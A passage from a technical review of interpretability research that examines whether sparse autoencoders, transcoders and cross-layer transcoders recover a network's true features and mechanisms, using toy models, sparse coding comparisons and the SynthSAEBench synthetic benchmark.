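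Researchers can also change the network being studied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes work that constrains a model's activations to be sparse sums of directions with little overlap. Each activation then has only one sparse description, and the features can be recovered reliably. The model keeps most of its task performance. But the dictionary describes the constrained model, and the original may have represented the same information differently.

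## Do the learned features still work on unseen combinations?

If the training data contain every coloured shape except red triangles, a compositional dictionary can still represent a red triangle, but a dictionary with one latent per object has no latent for it. Both reconstruct the 14 coloured shapes in the training data perfectly, so reconstruction error on those shapes does not distinguish the two dictionaries.

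The compound dictionary cannot make up for the missing latent by mixing the others. The vectors do satisfy

$$v_{red,\,triangle} = v_{red,\,square} + v_{blue,\,triangle} - v_{blue,\,square}$$

but latents cannot be negative, so there is no way to subtract the blue square. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally long, the best remaining code uses six latents (the two other red shapes and the four other triangles) and still misses 27% of the vector's squared length.

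Researchers call this change a compositional distribution shift, meaning that the test data combine familiar features in ways the training data did not. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone whose window always shows a tree beside a sidewalk. That person could describe the view with one word, "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, they would need a second word that cancels the sidewalk, and separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would then have been better. This is why Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem assumes that every combination of features occurs in the data.

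### Pair latents in modular addition

The addition network of Nanda and colleagues suits this test because it trained on 30% of the pairs and learned to add the rest correctly. If a dictionary fails on an unseen pair, the cause is not that the network failed to generalise.

In the same idealised embedding, with five circles of radius 1, placing the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ side by side makes each pair a vector of 20 numbers with a squared length of 10. A dictionary could have one latent for each of the roughly 3,830 training pairs, which would fit in an SAE with 4,096 latents.

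A one-layer encoder can isolate these pairs. A pair's vector has a dot product of 10 with itself and at most 7.6 with any other pair's vector, because two different pairs share at most one number in the same position, which contributes 5, and the other position contributes at most 2.6. A threshold between 7.6 and 10 therefore leaves only the correct latent active. The L1 is 3.2 with one latent per pair, 4.5 with one latent per number in each position, and 12.7 with Fourier latents, so the sparsity penalty favours the pair latents.

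On the other 8,940 or so pairs, no latent reaches the threshold, and the reconstruction is just the constant bias. An SAE that always keeps its largest activation has no threshold, so some latent fires, but that latent stands for a different pair, and the reconstruction misses at least 42% of the squared length.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because very different dictionaries can pass. A dictionary with 226 latents, one for each number in each position, reconstructs every unseen pair because each number appeared with about 34 partners in training. A dictionary of 40 Fourier latents does equally well. To distinguish the two, a tester could leave one number, say 57, out of the dictionary's training data. The network would still have an embedding for 57, and the Fourier latents could reconstruct it, but the other dictionary would have no latent for it.

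### Two pairs seen, one held out

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this on synthetic data. Their smallest example has three factors, at most two of them active at once, with strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ between 0 and 1. All three are stored in two dimensions. The training data combine factor 1 with factor 2 and factor 2 with factor 3, while the test data combine factor 1 with factor 3. The task is to decide whether $z_1$ is above 0.5.

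In a simple example, the three directions are 120 degrees apart and the first is twice as long as the others. They divide the plane into three sectors, one for each pair of factors. A point's sector shows which factors are active, and its position within the sector gives their strengths, so both can be recovered. But the training data has no points in the sector for factors 1 and 3.

A linear probe can be perfect on the training pairs and still fail here. The directions satisfy

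$$A_3 = -\tfrac{1}{2}A_1 - A_2$$

so factor 3 looks partly like a negative amount of factor 1. On the held-out pair, the probe measures $z_1 - z_3/2$ instead of $z_1$. By Barin-Pacela and colleagues' formula, its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, and every error is a failure to notice that factor 1 is high.

A ReLU latent can fail in the same way. On the training pairs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_3/2)$ recovers factor 1 perfectly, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_3 - 2z_1)$ does the same for factor 3. On a held-out sample with $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_3 = 1$, both latents are zero, so both active factors are missing from the code.

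In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, even SAEs trained with the true factor strengths failed on the held-out pair. Adding a layer of 256 units to the encoder made recovery nearly perfect on the training pairs, but the SAE still represented every held-out sample using combinations from training. A larger encoder can fit more complicated functions, but the training data had no samples in the empty sector for it to fit.

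Sparse coding did recover the held-out pair. This older method has no trained encoder. For each activation vector $y$ and dictionary $D$, it searches for the code $h$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Dh\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

Barin-Pacela and colleagues use an algorithm called FISTA for the search. Leaving out a term that speeds it up, it starts with $h = 0$ and repeats the step

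$$h \leftarrow S\big(h - \eta D^{\top}(Dh - y)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $S$ moves every activation towards zero by a fixed amount, setting the smallest to exactly zero. The difference $Dh - y$ is the current reconstruction error, so each latent changes only in response to what the whole code has not yet explained. The search uses only the dictionary and the current activation, which means an unseen pair is no harder than a familiar one if the dictionary is right.

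### Is the dictionary or the encoder at fault?

An SAE could fail on new combinations because its decoder directions are wrong or because its encoder picks the wrong latents. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated these causes in larger experiments, with 50 to 10,000 factors and usually ten active at once. Factor 1 occurred only with factors from the first half of the list in training, and only with factors from the second half in the test.

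FISTA with the true dictionary predicted the label for factor 1 with about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every size. With a learned dictionary, its accuracy was 92% with up to 500 factors, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. Predictions from SAE codes were not consistently more accurate than the probe's.

The researchers then kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They scored the codes by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches latents to factors one to one and averages the correlations between their strengths. For most SAE types, the MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. Better inference did not fix these SAEs, so their main problem was incorrect decoder directions rather than the encoder.

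Top-$k$ SAEs were an exception. With 100 factors, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA using this dictionary had an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half the latents that the SAE's own encoder activated were correct. In a separate experiment with the same number of factors, the MCC of these SAEs levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45 as training data increased, even on familiar combinations. So the encoder seems to be the bigger problem for small top-$k$ SAEs. With 5,000 factors, their dictionaries were poor too, and only 3% of the latents they activated were correct.

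The SAEs also score low on familiar combinations, so much of their failure is not caused by novelty. A low cosine similarity can mean either that a latent has merged factors that occurred together or that it has not learned any factor well.

### The encoder inference gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the code an encoder produces in one pass and the best sparse code for the same activation and dictionary. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-layer encoder always has this gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active at once. This holds even when each sample has few enough active features for an ideal method to recover them.

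The correct strength of factor 1 is one linear function of the activation in the sector it shares with factor 2 and a different linear function in the sector it shares with factor 3. A ReLU latent is computed from only one linear function, so it would make errors even if the training data included all three pairs.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, proved a similar limit for noisy data and any function of a single weighted sum. They compare the problem to working out whether rain or a sprinkler wet the grass. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the grass is just as wet. A fixed weighted sum cannot express this, because how much one piece of evidence counts depends on the other evidence.

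A deeper encoder can do better, but *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. The encoder must also generalize to the held-out pair, because its gap can be almost zero on familiar combinations and still be large on new ones.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap with 16 features, three of them active at a time, in eight dimensions. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer had an MCC nearly 10% higher than the SAE's, and optimising each code separately did best. When the dictionary also had to be learned, optimising codes for the SAE's dictionary scored about the same as using the SAE's own encoder. Sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary, scored over 10% higher. This agrees with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' result that better inference helps little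 if the dictionary is poor.

The two faults are also linked during training. As Vafaii and colleagues point out, an SAE updates its dictionary using the codes it infers, so wrong codes lead to wrong directions. Their method, BeFOND, finds each code by repeated updates in which overlapping latents compete, and adjusts the dictionary's learning rule so that it does not learn rare features more slowly than common ones. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND trained on about 6 million tokens detected concepts as well as existing SAEs trained on 8 billion. This is good evidence for improving inference and dictionary learning together, but the comparison did not hold out combinations of concepts.

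### Does a yellow shovel keep the latents for a shovel?

If latents stand for separate features, those active for two features together should be the ones active for each feature alone. *Beyond a Bag of Features* measures this by comparing two sets. $U$ contains every latent that fires for either feature alone, and $S$ contains the latents that fire when both are present:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|S\cap U|}{|U|},\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S\cap U|}{|S|},\qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|S\cap U|}{|S\cup U|}$$

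Recall falls when expected latents don't fire, precision falls when unexpected ones do, and the Jaccard score falls in either case. A dictionary with a separate latent for each feature scores 1 on all three. If a latent for the pair fires instead of the two single-feature latents, all three scores are 0.

In the toy model with 10 to 100 planted features, SAEs usually scored between 0.8 and 1. Any two features occurred together in about 4% of samples, so every pair appeared in the training data, and merging features would have had little benefit. In larger versions with up to 5,000 features, scores were poor when the SAE had far too few latents and rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features. The measure can be misleading for very small dictionaries, where many inputs may activate the same few latents and so appear consistent.

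The same study then used SAEs for language models including GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Gemma 3. It compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", counting only the latents active at the noun. Across 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives, typically 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents stopped firing, and more were lost as adjectives were added. (A top-$k$ SAE cannot pass this test, because any new latent has to displace an old one.)

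The study considers several explanations for the losses. Interference seemed too weak to cause losses this large. Feature absorption should have been less common in Matryoshka SAEs, but their losses followed the same broad pattern as those of other designs. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. At the noun itself, most of these latents now had scores close to the level needed to fire, and few had strongly negative scores. Some of the missing information may therefore have been present in earlier layers and faded by the layer where the SAE was applied.

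These losses are weaker evidence against SAEs than failures in the toy model would be. In the toy model, the activation for two features is the sum of their separate activations by construction. In a language model, adding "yellow" changes how the network processes "shovel" and moves the noun to a later position, so the original activation may no longer be part of the new one. The instability in the set of active latents could therefore come from the network as well as from the dictionary.

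A direct test would keep known combinations of concepts out of a dictionary's training text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark does this. Instead, they tested text classification on Gemma 2 2B, where sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, a probe on the raw activations 95.6%, and a top-$k$ SAE 94.6%. The order matches their synthetic results, but the margins are small and the test does not involve unseen combinations.

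### What per-input sparse coding costs

FISTA needs 100 to 300 steps for each activation, and in the form that Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe, the amount of computation per step grows with the square of the dictionary size. For their smaller language model, with 512 dimensions and 2,048 latents, 200 steps take about 800 times as many multiplications as one pass through an SAE encoder.

Other methods also need more computation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds latents one at a time and recalculates their activations. For an ordinary SAE, this was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder. In a design where each latent connects to only a few dimensions, one step was enough, and pursuit was only 2.6 times slower. In that design, pursuit chose about 82% of the same latents as the encoder and improved reconstruction only slightly. Larger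 synthetic tests show that matching pursuit can also overfit.

Sparse coding also stops working when it cannot learn a good dictionary. With 10,000 factors, its MCC fell to about 0.3 on both familiar and new combinations, although FISTA with the true dictionary still did well. Sparse coding also failed when many factors were active at once. On GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues found sparse coding's latents no easier to interpret than an SAE's, which they think was probably due to poor training. The latents of an SAE with a deeper encoder were clearly easier to interpret.

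Better inference also doesn't change the objective. Suppose a dictionary for modular addition contains latents for pairs, for single numbers and for Fourier features. On a familiar pair, sparse coding would choose the pair latent because that code has the lowest L1 penalty. An exact search finds the lowest-penalty code more reliably than an SAE encoder does, even when the network computes with the variables that have the highest penalty.

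## Can a dictionary match a layer's output by a different mechanism?

If a transcoder for an addition network had one latent for each pair of numbers, it could have zero error on those pairs while working as a lookup table instead of adding.

Olah argues that a transcoder's mechanism can diverge only so far from the network's, because each transcoder has to match the true output of a single layer. Similarly, a sorting program that has to match the contents of another program's memory after every step can do little differently. But a transcoder can still compute a single layer's output in a different way. It usually has many more latents than the layer has neurons, and its loss penalises using them, so the method with the lowest loss may not be the one the layer uses.

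### A latent for one repeated input

Olah demonstrated this with a layer that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two ReLU neurons per dimension:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each $x_i$ is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer recovers the algorithm almost exactly, with one latent for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and one for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$ in each dimension. (Olah applied the L1 penalty to the tanh of the activations, which comes closer to counting active latents. With plain L1, the transcoder filled its spare capacity with duplicates.)

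Olah then replaced a fraction of the training inputs with copies of a single vector, $p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots]$. The layer has no special treatment for $p$ and still handles each dimension separately. But the transcoder gained a latent that adds

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Olah calls this a datapoint feature.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. The product $p \cdot x$ is the sum of the first three inputs, which is 3 at $p$, so the latent has an activation of 1 and outputs exactly $p$. This output is correct, but it uses one active latent, while the layer's own algorithm uses three. On other inputs, the latent fires only if the first three entries add up to more than 2, which happens on about one ordinary input in 48,000 if each entry is nonzero a tenth of the time.

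A datapoint feature forms only if the input $p$ recurs in the transcoder's training data and the loss rewards sparsity. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the sparsity penalty, their product determined whether the feature formed. This makes sense because the penalty sets how much the latent lowers the loss each time $p$ appears, and the repetition sets how often $p$ appears.

Olah chose a repetition rate of 5% so that memorisation would be marginal, and the datapoint feature still formed. The latents for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ also changed. If they had kept firing on $p$, the output there would have been twice as large as it should be, so their directions rotated until they no longer fired on it. One encoder that would do this for the first dimension is

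$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3)$$

which is 0 at $p$ and still equals $x_1$ when $x_1$ is positive and the other two are zero. Now take the input (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), with zeros elsewhere. The layer outputs 0.6 in all three dimensions. With three rotated latents of this kind and the datapoint latent above, the transcoder outputs nothing at all, because 1.8 is below the threshold of 2 and the rotated latents cancel. Yet this input lies on the straight line between the zero vector and $p$, and the transcoder is exactly right at both ends. The trained weights may fail in other places, but any latent for $x_1$ that switches off at $p$ has to depend on $x_2$ or $x_3$, and the layer's neuron for $x_1$ does not.

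A similar latent in an SAE would be easier to defend, because $p$ is a common pattern in the activations. In a transcoder for a language model, a datapoint feature could be correct, because language models very likely memorise some passages and the transcoder should have latents for them. It is an error here only because we know from the absolute-value layer's formula that the layer has memorised nothing.

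Olah presents all this as preliminary, asking readers to treat it like a colleague talking for a few minutes at a lab meeting and to have low confidence in the claims. But the construction is simple enough to check by hand, so the caveat matters more for how often this happens in real models than for whether it can happen.

### Comparing derivatives

At $p$, the transcoder gives the right output but responds wrongly to small changes in the input. A layer's Jacobian is the table of these responses, with one row per output and one column per input. For the first three dimensions at $p$, with $\lambda = 1$, the two Jacobians are

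$$J_{\mathrm{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A slight increase in $x_1$ changes only $y_1$ in the layer, but it changes all three outputs in the transcoder.

The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is the sum, over its active neurons, of each neuron's output weights times its input weights. It stays the same if the neurons are reordered, or if one neuron's input weights double and its output weights halve. So it can be used to compare two sets of weights that do the same thing but look different.

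Olah therefore added the squared difference between the Jacobians to the transcoder's loss. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive, so the training multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results, which has the same effect on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_v \lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\,v\rVert_2^2$$

This Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature from the toy model. The latents for the first three dimensions remained slightly rotated.

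A transcoder can exploit the new term by using latents that have steep slopes but barely fire. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x_1 - 99.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 at $x_1 = 1$. With an output weight of 0.01, it adds 0.0001 to the output but 1 to the derivative. The L1 penalty for this latent is almost zero, while L0 would count it as active like any other. The tanh penalty helps because it is closer to L0. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

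Superposition is a more basic difficulty. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features. When the feature is present, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction of response, for the feature itself, and nine weak ones, for the other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched this Jacobian perfectly would also reproduce the nine weak responses, which are interference. So a good transcoder should match the Jacobian closely but not perfectly, and nobody has worked out how close the match should be.

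### How well do real transcoders match?

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared transcoders' Jacobians with the original layer's in an 18-layer language model. The match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. Part of the mismatch comes from the transcoder's design, because each active latent reads only one direction. A transcoder with 50 active latents can therefore respond to changes in at most 50 directions, however large its dictionary is. Lindsey and colleagues proposed replacing latents with sparsely active linear maps, each of which can respond to many directions. These maps matched the original layer's Jacobian considerably better for the same number of active units.

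*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examined which latents are responsible for the match between a transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. For a transcoder on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Some of the transcoder's latents were near-copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. Those latents alone matched the layer's Jacobian as well as the whole transcoder did, while the remaining latents alone reached a similarity of only about 0.05.

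This could mean that most latents describe computations the layer doesn't perform. But a layer in superposition has a blurred Jacobian, so even an ideal transcoder would score below 1, and latents that copy neurons also copy those neurons' share of the blur. Still, the gap between 0.3 and 0.05 is hard to explain by blur alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski also retrained a transcoder from a different random start and found that most of the latents that reappeared were neuron copies, which fits the first explanation. These results don't favour going back to SAEs, which recovered the true output directions less well than transcoders in the testbed of *Sparse Transformer* (2026).

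### Skipping a step

The requirement to match every layer's output is a weaker safeguard for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). In a CLT, a latent that reads from one layer can write to the output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output of layer $l$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\,l'\to l}\, a^{l'}$$

where $a^{l'}$ holds the activations of the latents that read from layer $l'$. Researchers introduced CLTs because consecutive layers often strengthen the same feature, and an ordinary transcoder needs a new latent for it in every layer. But a CLT can also predict a late layer's output straight from an early layer's input, leaving out whatever the network computes in between.

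*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows this happening in a small hand-built network. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

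If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The second layer has one neuron, which fires only when both pairs differ:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents available per layer. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer latents and none from the second layer. Four of the eight represent the four inputs that make the expression true, and they write the final answer as well as the intermediate values. The other four activate when one of the XORs is false and cancel outputs that should not be there. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but their second-layer latents read from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

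Anyone tracing the CLT's connections would conclude that the first layer computes the answer by itself. But in the network, removing the second layer's neuron destroys the answer, and so does cutting the connection that carries the first layer's results to it. Cutting that connection also distinguishes this case from the one CLTs were designed for, where two layers add to the same feature and neither depends on the other's result. In that case, the feature should remain after the cut.

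One objection in the online discussion was that a single layer can compute this function, so a one-step CLT need not be wrong. This particular network takes two steps, and the researchers replied that their goal was to learn how it gets its answer, not to reconstruct its output.

The loss favors one latent over a separate latent for each layer. Suppose a first-layer latent with an activation of 1 already writes a vector of length 1 to the first layer's output. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to the second layer's output, the combined length rises from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$. The usual CLT penalty is based on this combined length, so the extra output adds 0.41 to the penalty, while a new latent in the second layer would add 1. Across $N$ layers, the penalty is $\sqrt{N}$ for one latent and $N$ for separate latents. If the CLT instead has a fixed number of active latents, the additional outputs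 add no penalty.

### Would new inputs reveal the difference?

A commenter asked for a test on inputs other than +1 and −1, reasoning that if the CLT has the wrong mechanism, it should give wrong outputs somewhere, and the separate transcoders might do better there. The researchers agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the network on new data. But they think faithfulness requires more than this, because two networks could multiply all numbers correctly by different methods, such as repeated addition and long multiplication. The commenter replied that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs.

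We can try the test on a simplified shortcut, with one latent for each of the four true inputs. The latent for $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$ is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

and the other three differ only in their signs. On the 16 binary inputs, the sum of the four latents equals $i$. It also equals $i$ for every other input between −1 and 1, so no test in that range would find an error. The two only separate further out. With $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$, the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

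The trained CLT has different latents, so it might fail sooner or in other places. But in this example a dictionary that skips a step could pass a fairly broad test on new inputs. Cutting the connection between the layers would expose the problem immediately.

### Skipped steps in language models

If early latents substitute for later ones, a CLT should have many active latents in its first layers and few in its last. The researchers found this in GPT-2 Small. The first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, whereas separate transcoders trained jointly on the same model had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's direct contribution to the predicted word came from the first two layers, whereas with separate transcoders the contribution built up steadily across the model. The Gemma comparison is less controlled because it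 used dictionaries from different research groups.

The two kinds of dictionary can also lead to different accounts of the same behaviour. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" almost with certainty. The separate transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs that helped produce this prediction. These latents also fired on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 texts without them, so they were not specific to the licence. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The CLT had no such latents, and its connections ran mostly from individual words to the output, which suggests that the model purely memorised the phrase.

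The latents for verb lists affect the model's output, so an account that leaves them out is probably incomplete. However, the mechanism the model actually uses for this sentence isn't known. The researchers acknowledge that it might be a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT would be right.

An uneven distribution of latents is also weak evidence by itself, because some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, which could distribute 360 active latents per token freely among the layers. Most layers from the 10th to the 22nd, which include the hardest to reconstruct, received 12 to 14 latents. The third layer received 13.8 although it was easy to reconstruct, and the last received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both the high number in early layers and the low number in the last layers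 to early latents being able to write to later layers while using little of the total. The incentive therefore seems to operate in a larger model too, but it did not push nearly everything into the first layers.

Their CLT also scored higher than the alternatives on measures of how much of a prediction is due to the latents rather than to reconstruction error. These measures would not detect a skipped step, because the CLT for the Boolean network has no reconstruction error.

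The researchers' preferred remedy for skipped steps is to penalise a latent's output to each layer separately, so that writing to $N$ layers incurs a penalty of $N$. They had not tested it. A commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how the active latents were distributed. Another option is to let latents write only to the next few layers, which prevents long jumps but still allows short ones.

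### Decomposing the weights instead

The training data for the Boolean CLT already contained every possible binary input, so more data of that kind could not have ruled out the shortcut. In both toy models, the loss is lower when error is low and few latents are active, and more than one algorithm meets both conditions. Ruling out the wrong algorithms requires information from inside the network, such as its Jacobian or weights.

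Weight-based decomposition, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced in its current form, uses the network's own weights. It looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few pieces needed on any one input. In the version by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, each piece of a weight matrix has one input direction $v_c$ and one output direction $u_c$:

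$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

A small trained function predicts which pieces an input needs. Training then shrinks the other pieces by random amounts, and the network's output has to stay the same whichever combination of them remains.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on several toy models with known mechanisms. One network computes $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, a task similar to Olah's absolute values. The method found 100 pieces in the input weights, one for each function, and matching pieces when the neurons were spread over two or three layers. In another network, one layer copies two numbers. A transcoder can keep dividing such a layer into narrower latents to gain sparsity, but this method used only two of the 20 available pieces.

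None of these networks had a repeated input or a two-step circuit like the Boolean one, so the comparison with transcoders is indirect. Still, there is a good argument that the method should resist datapoint features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) considers a decomposition with a separate piece for every training input. Each piece reproduces the right output on its own input, so the decomposition would look perfect if all the unneeded pieces were always absent. But the random shrinking sometimes leaves them in, and they disturb the output. In the absolute-value layer, a special piece for $p$ would make the ordinary pieces for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ unnecessary at $p$. If training left those in as well, the output at $p$ would double.

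The 2026 version also searches for the most damaging combination of unneeded pieces instead of relying on random combinations. In a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available rose from half the usual number to four times as many. Transcoders for the same model used more latents whenever more were available.

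The guarantee is far from complete, because removing pieces that the method labels unnecessary can still wreck the output. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of these pieces to remove, the model's predictions had shifted by a KL divergence of 0.83 (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is 0 if they are identical). After 320 steps, the divergence was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because an extensive search can combine harmless interference from many unused pieces into a large effect. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

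## Do the failures persist in larger tests with known features?

Many of the failures in toy models involve fewer than ten features, and some depend on a coincidence, such as two features that always appear at the same strength. Such coincidences might average out in a larger dataset. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, can test this because it gives every SAE design the same data, built from 16,384 known features.

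### Planting 16,384 features

For each sample, the generator draws one random number per feature, with some correlation between the numbers, and a feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make the most common features appear in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%, a long tail like that of word frequencies. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A child feature can appear only with its parent, and children of the same parent exclude each other. For example, an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. The generator then gives each present feature a strength and adds up the features' directions, scaled by their strengths. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.

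The feature directions are close to random, so in 768 dimensions the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because they expect SAEs for language models to also be too narrow.

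Their matching score, the one-to-one variant of MMCS, uses the pairing of latents and features with the highest total similarity and averages over the pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(m,N)}\sum_{(i,j)}\lvert d_i\cdot g_j\rvert$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and all directions have length 1. This score compares directions, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the same abbreviation for one that compares activations. With 4,096 latents, the average includes only 4,096 features, so a narrow dictionary can still score 1.

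The F1 score measures whether a latent fires at the right times. It takes the feature closest to the latent in direction and combines two proportions. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fires:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If absorption keeps an otherwise perfect "dog" latent from firing on labradors, and a fifth of all dogs are labradors, the latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

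No SAE had an average F1 as high as that faulty latent. Matryoshka SAEs came closest, with about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so a single linear readout can extract the information from the activations. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision.

Researchers see similar results in language models, where SAE latents also classify concepts less well than supervised probes do, and Matryoshka SAEs also do well on benchmarks despite poor reconstruction. Two other popular designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, were nearly tied on SynthSAEBench, as they are on language models. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

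Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs and their training are the bottleneck, because they built the data as sparse sums of directions. That follows for these data, but a language model could present difficulties that nobody has thought to include in synthetic data. They also had to guess the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the depth of the trees, because nobody knows these for a language model.

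### Better reconstruction from worse features

SynthSAEBench gives a reason to be cautious about assuming that a more careful encoder would improve SAEs, even though sparse coding recovered unseen combinations much better than SAE encoders did in earlier tests. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains, for $k$ steps in total. It does this without a trained encoder.

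Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of all the designs but some of the worst matching and F1 scores. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso stored the same features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. As fewer dimensions crowded the features together, reconstruction got worse for the other designs but improved for Matching Pursuit, even as its matching and F1 scores fell.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. The best of 4,096 random latents removes about 5% of the squared length of the remaining error in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. The SAEs in this experiment took 25 such steps, so in a crowded space they could remove much of the error with latents that match no feature. An ordinary encoder chooses all its latents at once, so it can't use these chance overlaps with the error as easily.

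This result is compatible with the earlier success of sparse coding, which used an L1 penalty and a different search. But it means that tests of better inference methods also have to check the features, because Matching Pursuit would have looked like the best design by reconstruction error alone.

### High explained variance, wrong directions

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high explained variance means an SAE has found the correct features. The researchers planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity.

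When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. An ordinary top-$k$ SAE recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data, so an SAE can solve this problem.

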